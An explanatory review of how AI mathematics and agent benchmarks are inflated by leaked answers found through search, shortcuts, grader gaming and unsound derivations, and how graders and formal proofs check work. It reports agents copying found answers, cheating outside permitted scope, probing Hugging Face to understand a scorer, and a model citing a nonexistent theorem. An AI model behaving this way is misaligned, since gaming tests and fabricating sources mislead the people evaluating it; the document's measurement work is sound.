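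On the AIME question about number bases, an agent with web access can work out that b + 7 must divide 56, then open a page of solutions and read the answer, 70. Its score therefore combines answers it derived with answers it looked up. Code tools have a similar effect, because a program can download a page or read a file as well as calculate.

### Test questions in the search results

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions on subjects from mathematics to the social sciences. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data sets. In one case, an agent compared its own calculation with the answer it had found and submitted the one it had found.

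When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, a background page from NIST, the US standards agency, gives this figure but omits that it applies only to those questions. A drop of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions would lower the overall score by about half a point.

When one agent repeated the leaked GPQA questions with the site hosting the copies blocked, its accuracy fell. The repeat was important because, with the site available, the agents had done no better on the leaked questions than on the rest. The leaked questions may have been harder, which would have hidden the benefit of the leak.

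Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages published before each test was released. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam fell but stayed well above the scores without search. A date limit removes posted solutions, but it also removes useful later material, and pages with missing dates can remain in the results. It would not remove the earlier Quora question that closely resembles the AIME problem.

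### Three levels of leakage

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, followed agents through six medical tests. A deep research agent searches repeatedly, reads pages and combines what it finds. The researchers mostly used Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, because they could see every search it made and every page it opened. They distinguished three levels of leakage:

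- a metadata leak, in which the search results include the address of a site that hosts the test or similar exam questions
- a question-context leak, in which the agent retrieves the question's wording or source passage without the answer
- an explicit answer leak, in which the agent retrieves both the question and the answer

The table shows how often the agent's current answer was right at the time of a leak and one turn later. The test is MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

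| Level of leak | Number of leaks | Right at the time | Right one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 7,543 | 27.71% | 16.62% |
| Question context | 569 | 14.24% | 25.66% |
| Explicit answer | 769 | 19.25% | 79.45% |

The researchers counted a turn without an answer as wrong, so the low starting figures are partly due to the agent still searching. Even so, only the explicit leak made a large difference. Some websites listed the answer options in a different order. This misled the agent at first, but it often corrected itself within another turn or two.

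The agent found an explicit answer for nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. Its overall accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 72.5% with search turned off. Based on the published counts, the agent answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly and 85% of the others. If the leaked questions were otherwise as easy as the rest, the leaks added about 2.4 points to the score, a small part of the 14.8-point gain from search. If the agent would have done no better on the leaked questions without the leaks than it did with search turned off, the leaks added about 5.4 points.

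Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the score inflation at up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those without a metadata leak (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by at most about two percentage points. The rest of the difference may be due to how hard the questions were.

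An agent can also find leaked answers often and gain little from them. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. It missed only three questions without search, so the leaked answers had little to correct. The formula for inflated scores gives a strong model a small gain for the same reason. The same rate of leakage could have added far more on a test where the agent usually failed.

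### Credit for finding the source paper

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. They asked whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. A language model first judged the runs from their records, and a validation step then checked that the evidence it cited existed. An agent that opened a hidden file but did not use it would not count.

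The problem was worst on Frontier Science, a set of science questions from OpenAI. Agents often found the paper behind a question and copied its solution instead of deriving one. The audit found a shortcut in 331 of the 494 runs that passed (67.0%). These 331 runs were about a third of all 960 attempts. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, were similar.

The true share may be higher. Among 53 runs that people labelled by hand, the automatic audit missed 9 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine derivations.

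Shao, Chen and colleagues report that removing access to the answers lowered the Frontier Science score by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure equals the gap between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). The researchers describe it as a comparison on the same tasks, but the runs that found the paper may have differed in other ways. For example, an agent that searches persistently may also reason persistently. I would therefore treat the figure as a rough estimate.

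Among the other benchmarks, the audit found shortcuts in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab, a set of research and optimisation tasks, and in none of the runs on several others. For some benchmarks, the researchers had selected runs that already looked suspicious, so the results don't give a general rate of shortcut use.

### Cheating in government evaluations

The agents on Frontier Science may not have broken any rule, but Hamin and Edelman's definition of cheating doesn't require breaking one. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a report for CAISI, they say an agent cheats if it exploits a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how the test works, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. They call it solution contamination when the agent gets information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming when it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

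CAISI searched its old evaluation logs with a language model and had people check the successful cases. Agents had succeeded through solution contamination in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% of those from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs. Grader gaming was more common on an internal hacking test, at 4.8%. These are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. CAISI also found that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways failed much more often than they succeeded.

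Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models tried to cheat, which it defines as going outside the permitted scope of a task or doing something the rules forbid. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests did so, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. The 14.1% can't be compared directly with CAISI's 0.3%, which counts only successes and comes from older models on different tasks.

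NIST also describes a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that used impossible versions of common tests. Passing an impossible task is clear evidence of cheating, much as repeating a planted wrong answer is clear evidence of copying. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. This could distort comparisons, since a model that cheats would score higher than an equally able one that doesn't.

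Developers sometimes correct their own scores for leaks. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding 11 unintended solutions. The model still solved 8 of those problems when Anthropic repeated them without the leaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 unintended solutions but solved only 5 of those problems without the leaks, and Anthropic lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%. Agents may also look for something other than the answers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

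### The same question with a right or wrong source

Logs can show that an agent found an answer, but not what it would have done otherwise. Luo and Peng's experiment with planted sources, which they call AcquaBench, tests this directly. Its three conditions are CLEAN (no added source), GOLD (a source with the right answer) and SHAM (a matching source with a wrong answer). If Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the two main comparisons are

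GOLD − CLEAN = average of (Y with the right answer − Y with no added source)

GOLD − SHAM = average of (Y with the right answer − Y with the wrong answer).

The first measures how much the leak raises the score. The second tests whether success depends on the source's answer being right, or whether any extra source of that kind would have helped.

In one example, an agent was asked who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. Without an added source, it gave three wrong names. With a source that named Alain Robbe-Grillet, it answered correctly, and when the source named someone else, it gave that name instead.

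The main experiment used 135 questions. The agents got their information through four channels (document search, a tool, a memory store and messages from another agent), so each model had 540 attempts per condition.

| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD − CLEAN | GOLD − SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 | 23.9 |
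| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 | 19.1 |

All three models did 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points better with the right answer than with the wrong one. These differences were calculated before rounding. The four channels all searched the same store of documents and returned the same results in different formats, so they are not four separate confirmations.

The larger Qwen model's lead of 5.0 points became a deficit of 0.6 points with the right answer, but shrank only to 4.3 points with the wrong one.

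The data support the claim that the leak narrowed the gap, since the 95% interval for the difference between the two gains runs from 0.2 to 10.9 points, but the order may not have reversed. Luo and Peng also took the questions that a model had failed without a source and compared how often it succeeded with the right and wrong sources. The difference in success rates was almost the same for both models, though the estimate was imprecise. The smaller model may therefore have gained more partly because it had more failures to fix.

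Another version split the answer between two sources. One reported that a film was dedicated to someone identified only by a code, and the other gave the name behind the code. Llama still scored 11.8 points higher with the right pair of sources than with the wrong pair, and the larger Qwen model scored 14.6 points higher. But a detector that looked for a single page containing both the question's words and the agent's answer failed. When one source held everything, it separated leaked successes from unaided ones with an AUROC of 0.93 for Llama. With two sources, its AUROC fell to 0.38. Searches that look for the question and answer together could miss similar leaks on the web.

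AcquaBench used small models from 2024 and questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from Wikipedia. Results could differ in mathematics. An agent can calculate whether 21 and 49 are valid bases, but not who wrote a screenplay, so a wrong answer might mislead it less often in mathematics. A right answer would still save it the derivation. The leak was also artificial. Each question came with a short, direct statement of the answer, and the selection favoured questions with short answers. The results show that agents use such answers, but not how often they would find them on the web or how much a leak would add to a mathematics score.

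### When looking it up is part of the work

CAISI counts information as a leak if it goes beyond what the agent was meant to have and would have in the realistic setting that the test imitates. By this standard, looking up a published solution is cheating in a test that imitates the AIME, since contestants can't read the solutions during the contest. The same search is good practice in a test that imitates mathematical research, since mathematicians are supposed to read the literature so that they don't spend months re-proving published results.

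One AutoLab task asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted a published network with 60 comparisons and got full marks. Shao, Chen and colleagues found no sign that it had searched for one independently. An engineer who needed a sorting network should also use a published one. Doing so is a problem only if someone takes the score as evidence that the agent can discover such networks.

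Searching can also be the skill under test. In *Re²Math* (2026), a model must find a theorem that supplies a missing step in research-level mathematics. Each model chooses what to search for, but all search the same fixed collection instead of the live web. On the live web, a model could score well by finding the source of the question without recognising which theorem the argument needed.

A website lists more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and "open" there means roughly that nobody has found a published solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the model located existing solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. Finding them was useful, but people can easily mistake it for solving the problems, and it isn't evidence that the model could have done so.

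A count of problems solved by AI can mix new solutions with ones already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study of 700 Erdős problems that classed 13 as addressed. The AI system produced apparently new solutions to five, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature. Sometimes people find the earlier solution only afterwards. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists problem 397 among those that AI solved in January 2026, but the problem had appeared in China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad. For problem 728, a forum member who was good at finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concludes that the AI had no earlier solution to copy, but notes that nobody can prove that none exists.

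*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao on the wide range between copying a solution and inventing a method. At one end, a model reproduces a solution it has seen, and towards the other, it combines known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it. AI systems have clearly gone beyond copying in some cases. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, singles out the unit distance problem and two others as famous questions that AI solved after many papers had made only partial progress.

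Adamczewski and Bloom built their test so that an agent can use the literature but can't find the answer in it. They chose 68 open conjectures and required a proof or disproof that a computer can check, so the grader needs no reference answer. The agents have no internet access, but they can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. With one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the conjectures and the other four models solved none.

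Such a test loses its value as models solve it, because a later model may be reproducing a published solution. Manrique, Xia and Szeider (2026) address this in *SqueezeBench* by asking for better bounds instead of final solutions. One of their ten problems is to find the shortest ruler with n marks on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. For three marks, the shortest has length 3, with marks at 0, 1 and 3. Nobody has a formula for the shortest length for every n, so the test keeps the best proved lower and upper bounds, and an agent succeeds by proving a better one, which the next agent then has to beat.

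The agents may search the web, and one adapted a published computer proof. The rules allow such reuse if the licence permits it and the agent credits the source. The starting bounds are deliberately weaker than the best published ones, so Manrique and colleagues report early improvements as catching up with the literature. Only a bound better than any published one rules out copying. In the first round, agents based on Claude Opus 5 had 82 improvements accepted, but none beat the best published bounds.

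## Checking the derivation instead of the final answer

Even when no answer has leaked, a model can reach the right result without deriving it. It can try numbers until one fits, extend a pattern from a few cases, or state a formula it can't justify. Final-answer scoring can't distinguish these responses from copied answers or sound derivations, so someone has to check whether the working supports the answer.

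### Solution hacking

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call such shortcuts solution hacking. A correct response is a hack if, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning that the problem is supposed to test with a shortcut that doesn't establish the answer. The researchers ask three questions about each response:

- Does the shortcut replace an essential step, or only an incidental one?
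- Does it bypass the ability that the problem targets, or use that ability in a different way?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

A valid method that differs from the reference solution is not a hack. Trying every case is fine too, if the response shows that it has covered them all.

One clear hack came from a problem about the longest possible tour of 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model wrote that for an even number of points, 2m, the maximum "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2. It checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points and then used it for 1,038, without arguing that it holds in general.

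Experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics or chemistry labelled 300 solutions that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to hard problems. They judged 35.2% of all the solutions and 45.9% of the mathematics solutions to be hacks. These figures aren't estimates of how common hacks are, because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that an automatic checker had flagged as suspicious. Only one expert labelled each solution.

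To cover more responses, the researchers used a panel of three language models, which agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. The panel flagged 2.2% of responses to easy problems, 28.3% of responses to competition problems and 37.4% of responses to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These rates include wrong responses, although the definition covers only correct ones. Part of the rise also comes from the choice of models, because leading models answered the easy problems, while the harder sets include responses from much weaker models. With only the strongest current model from each family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

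Ren and colleagues describe their hack rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 40 of 103 hacks that the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. But those error rates produce an undercount only if more than about 30% of responses are hacks. Among 1,000 responses with 200 hacks, the panel would flag about 122 correctly and 135 wrongly, so it would report too many. The panel's error rates may differ outside this unusual sample, however, and on easy problems its false-alarm rate must have been far lower. When the researchers corrected an earlier checker's results for the way they had chosen the sample, the estimates rose in all three subjects. An undercount is therefore plausible, but not certain for every model and test.

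### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

Ren and colleagues also propose a score that gives no credit for hacks. Let C be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let H be 1 if the panel flags the response as a hack. Then

derivation-adjusted accuracy = average of C · (1 − H).

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the competition and exam problems correctly, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those correct responses. Its derivation-adjusted accuracy is therefore 0.481 × 0.79, or 38.0%.

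| Model | Accuracy | Correct responses flagged as hacks | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third. Gemini's position is less certain than Kimi's because Gemini was on the judging panel and no model judged its own responses. Only two judges therefore assessed Gemini's responses, and both had to agree to flag one, while two votes out of three were enough for Kimi and GPT-5.5.

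The accuracy figures are also generous, because the grading accepted any numerical answer within 5% of the reference answer. On the AIME question about number bases, every whole number from 67 to 73 would pass.

In another experiment, the researchers told models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. The paper's introduction reports that on a set of hard mathematics problems, the strictest instruction cut accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, while derivation-adjusted accuracy fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. The models declined to answer 27.3% of the time. Of the 13.3 points lost, 7.3 came from responses the panel would have flagged and 6.0 from derivations it would have accepted, so the instruction also suppressed a good deal of sound work. The instruction looks better in the paper's detailed results for mathematics, where accuracy fell from 52.8% to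 44.0% but derivation-adjusted accuracy fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%.

Ren and colleagues argue that if the models had been able to derive the answers they reached by shortcuts, banning shortcuts should have raised derivation-adjusted accuracy. On competition mathematics, one version of the instruction banning shortcuts raised it from 51.9% to 56.2%. On the hardest problems it stayed about the same, which suggests that the models had used shortcuts there to reach answers they couldn't derive.

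### Six consecutive primes

The paper's main mathematical example is harder to classify. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model estimated the sixth root of N as about 200,162, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of consecutive primes until a product equaled N. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the number theory they expected.

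A smaller problem of the same kind shows why the search is sound. Suppose three consecutive primes multiply to 1,001. The cube root of 1,001 is just over 10, so the primes can't all be below 10 or all above it. That leaves 5 × 7 × 11 = 385 and 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. The second is the only solution, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. The same argument about the root leaves at most five runs of primes to try in the original problem.

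The search therefore establishes the answer, as the third question requires. The researchers' own guidelines also allow testing candidates when the check is conclusive. The response is a hack only if the problem was a test of some other method, and it isn't obvious what a better method would be. In cases like this, derivation-adjusted accuracy penalises a sound solution for departing from the expected method.

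The search would be unsound if the model had made up its primality tests. In another response, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number is 23² × 1,867. The automatic checker accepted the claim, and an expert found the error by doing the arithmetic.

### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined correct answers with unsound working from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model had learned through rewards for final answers alone. The researchers sorted the faults into six types:

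| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the result for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
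| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these faults are easy to repair, such as a missing check that x is not 0, which a reader can add. A miracle step can't be repaired this way, because the right result appears without any support. In one case, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two pairs failed, it wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without giving a reason. It then checked only n = 1 and gave the pair as the only solution.

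To find out where such results come from, the researchers had the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. Across four tests, the correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other faults. The sample had only 21 miracle steps, so this gap could be due to chance.

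Mang and colleagues think memorised answers are a likely contributor. They point out that the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems per attempt even with a chain of thought, so the problems weren't easy. Blind guessing can't explain the result either, because 64 different guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

But a model can also make an informed guess, and the paper's examples look a lot like informed guesses. One AIME problem is to count the numbers up to 2024 with a certain property, and the answer is 809. The model's guesses included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024. Another problem is about a triangle whose circumscribed circle has a radius of 13. Twelve of the 13 guesses in the paper are multiples of 13, including the correct answer, 468. A model could produce both sets of guesses from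 the numbers in the questions without having seen the answers. Changing the numbers, as Lan and colleagues did, is a better way to separate recall from guessing.

The more attempts a model gets at a problem, the more likely it is to reach the correct answer at least once through unsound working. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the Qwen3 model reached the correct answer at least once on about 58% of the 2024 AIME problems, but with sound working on only 26.7%. The 58% figure means very little, since 1,024 random guesses per problem would reach about 64%. When the researchers trained the model with rewards for the whole derivation, the share of problems it solved with sound working rose to 62.6%, and miracle steps became 71% less common.

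Stronger models also reached correct answers through unsound derivations. On 32 questions that the small model had never answered with a sound derivation, this happened in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Both models date from 2025, and these questions were unusually likely to expose the problem.

### Theorem statements that contain the answer

A problem that asks for a proof has no final answer to match, so the grader has to assess the argument. A computer can do this if the problem and the proof are written in a formal language such as Lean, which checks every inference and rejects any proof with an unjustified step.

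However, the formal statement may contain the answer. The answer to the AIME question about number bases is a number, but a theorem has to be a claim that is true or false. A natural version is "the sum of all bases b > 9 for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7 is 70". A system that proves this theorem has shown that 70 is correct, but it didn't have to find 70. This hardly matters for this problem, because the proof involves the same work as finding the answer. It matters much more when the answer is an unexpected formula or constant that a person might need weeks to guess.

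PutnamBench, a collection of formalised Putnam problems that Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues released in 2024, separates finding an answer from proving it. When a problem asks for a value, the theorem refers to a solution defined separately in the file. If the tester fills in that definition, the system only has to write the proof. If the tester leaves it blank, the system has to find the answer as well. Someone then also needs to check the form of the answer, because a system could define the solution as "the sum of all the bases that work" and prove the theorem in one line.

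### First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems they have solved but not published. In its first round, in February 2026, anyone could take part and nobody formally graded the results. OpenAI said that for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to present. The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten problems with known proofs of at most eight pages. They had dropped two other candidate problems after AI models found published results that nearly settled them. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Two or three experts read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections that any mathematician in the field could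 make without further review.

ProofCouncil, a program from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that calls several models, submitted passing solutions to six of the ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a system from UCLA each submitted five, and a system from Princeton submitted one. Together, the four systems solved seven problems. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on one problem because of errors on OpenAI's side, and the organisers thought it would probably have passed otherwise.

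Some of the problems included their answers, such as one that asked for a proof that √3 is the smallest possible limit for a certain quantity. Others left the answer open. One of these asked whether a certain kind of structure exists, and the Princeton system chose the wrong answer and tried to prove a false statement. The referees were grading the proof, whereas final-answer scoring would give credit to a random guess on that question half the time.

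The referees also caught a shortcut that resembles a leaked answer. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. The rest of the proof followed trivially from the quoted theorem.

A system can borrow from published work even when a problem's solution is unpublished. Three systems solved the √3 problem by adapting the author's published proof of a related result, and one of them followed that proof line by line in places without citing it. The best evidence of independent work came from a problem on random processes, where ProofCouncil used a different argument from the human solution and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless.

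In the third round, in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). At least one system solved each problem. The organisers now gave negative marks for wrong proofs, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no solution. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the scoring changed. Marking standards also differ more generally. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contrasts a policy that treats a missing nontrivial argument as a serious fault with one that can treat it as minor if the route is sound.

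Published rounds can leak too, because the organisers print each author's comments under the problem, and these often reveal the answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports removing the comments before running its own system on the third round.

### The Leipzig questions

Research-level questions can also have short final answers, which can be scored without reading the derivation. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 such questions from 49 mathematicians. Each builds on published research and has a definite answer, such as a number or a formula. The rules required answers that nobody could realistically guess in several tries. The organisers found this hard to achieve because several questions turned out to have very few possible answers.

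In May 2026, the best model solved 44 questions in a single run. In September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91, and only one question remains unsolved across all runs. But only the September models could search the web and run code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions with web search alone and 90 when it could also run code, though the second run used a somewhat higher effort setting. The questions had also been public since June, and the papers behind them are gradually appearing. Stump and colleagues expect later models to score higher for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, and say this may already have affected the September results.

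Correct answers that appear in only a few repeated runs raise the same doubts as miracle steps. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in only 15% of its runs but solved 44 questions at least once in 20 attempts. On 19 of those questions, it was right in three or fewer of the 20 attempts. The final answers can't show whether those rare successes came from good derivations or lucky guesses.

### Open problems

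An unsolved problem has no reference answer to leak, but people have to check that it is really unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had actually found existing solutions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

A year later, OpenAI's models did solve many open problems. The company released results on 372 of them on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were full solutions and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. One result was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". A mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) said it would have earned a human an instant Fields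 Medal.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper to explain it. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes the four checks:

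1. The theorem states the right problem. Alpöge used the definition already in Lean's library, which number theorists had examined before the proof existed.
2. The code compiles in full. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Nothing in the code changes a definition or adds an assumption. Checkers wrote out the hypothesis in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved the same statement.
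4. The result doesn't depend on a bug in Lean. Several independently written programs checked the whole proof.

Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so people still have to do the first check themselves and decide whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Final-answer scoring has no counterpart to this check. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the meaning of the formal statements for the October results.

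These proofs show that AI systems can produce mathematics that was not available to copy, but not how often a system would succeed on other problems. Even counting partial solutions, OpenAI's model succeeded on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had attempted. The Riemann proof is also evidence of what a person and a model can do together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

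The proofs are even weaker evidence of how a model earned its score on an ordinary test. A system that can prove a new theorem can still copy an answer from a web page when copying is easier. The systems in these projects also differ from those in most benchmark tables. Running ProofCouncil on ten problems in the third round of First Proof cost $1,888, while a typical AIME score comes from a single model answering each question for a tiny fraction of that. The best systems' ability to do original mathematics makes their high AIME scores more believable, but it doesn't show how many points a leak added to those scores, or to the score of a small model from 2024.

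## Graders that see the reference answer, and reference answers that are wrong

Expert review of derivations is slow and expensive, so researchers often have language models grade them. But a model may be unable to solve the problem it is grading. *Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the grader privileged information, such as a worked solution, that the model taking the test doesn't get. The grader can then compare the response with the solution instead of solving the problem, which lets a weaker model grade a stronger one.

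They tested this on olympiad-level problems, of which GPT-4 Turbo could solve only about 10%. Experts compared 136 pairs of responses, and the researchers measured how closely each grader's preferences matched the experts'. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the experts was 0.34 without the worked solution and 0.71 with it. A program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60, which was better than Claude without the solution.

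### What the reference adds

A grader can go wrong in more ways on a proof than on a final answer. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had experts score 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7, the scale used at mathematical olympiads. They then had other models grade the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme that lists the steps worth points, both, or neither. The table shows results for two of the six graders. Error is the average distance from the experts' score, and bias is the average amount by which the grader scored too high.

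| Shown to the grader | o3, error | o3, bias | DeepSeek-R1, error | DeepSeek-R1, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.84 | +2.58 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 2.74 | +2.45 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.36 | +0.73 |

Without either document, o3 scored proofs too high in over 60% of cases. Its scores for weak proofs, which the experts had given 0 to 2 points, were too high by an average of 1.7 points. But it was too hard on strong proofs, giving them about 0.8 points less than the grader with both documents did.

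Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found in *RefGrader* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was similarly generous when it graded olympiad proofs without a reference, although it separated nearly complete proofs from the rest quite well. They suggest that partial credit is harder because the grader has to judge how much progress an unfinished argument has made. A model may be unable to do that if it can't finish the argument by the same route.

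The marking schemes helped more than the reference solutions, and R1 gained almost nothing from the solutions alone. Some of the schemes' benefit may be specific to this test, because the experts had used the same ones. A grader given these schemes learns what these particular experts would reward, as well as which steps matter in the proof. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its agreement with the experts fell.

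Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, graders make many mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model given the reference solution and marking scheme reached 0.70, and the best model without them reached 0.53. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without the documents, because they often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

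These proofs were hard to grade partly because they were altered copies of correct solutions. Ma and colleagues found that their best grader sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme even though their central claims were false. This matters for leaks because a model that has seen the reference solution can easily write something that resembles it.

### Grading a problem without being able to solve it

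A grader that sees the reference answer can be accurate even on problems it can't solve. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench test. Experts judged 1,200 responses from six models. The researchers then asked models to pick the correct response from pairs in which exactly one was correct, and separated the questions each grader could answer from those it couldn't. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, where 0 again means agreement no better than chance.

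| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o had an expert's answer, it graded responses to questions it had failed almost as well as responses to questions it had answered correctly, so its accuracy as a grader was poor evidence that it could solve the questions itself. It graded worse with its own wrong answer as the reference than with no reference. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, graded better with the experts' answers than GPT-4o did without them.

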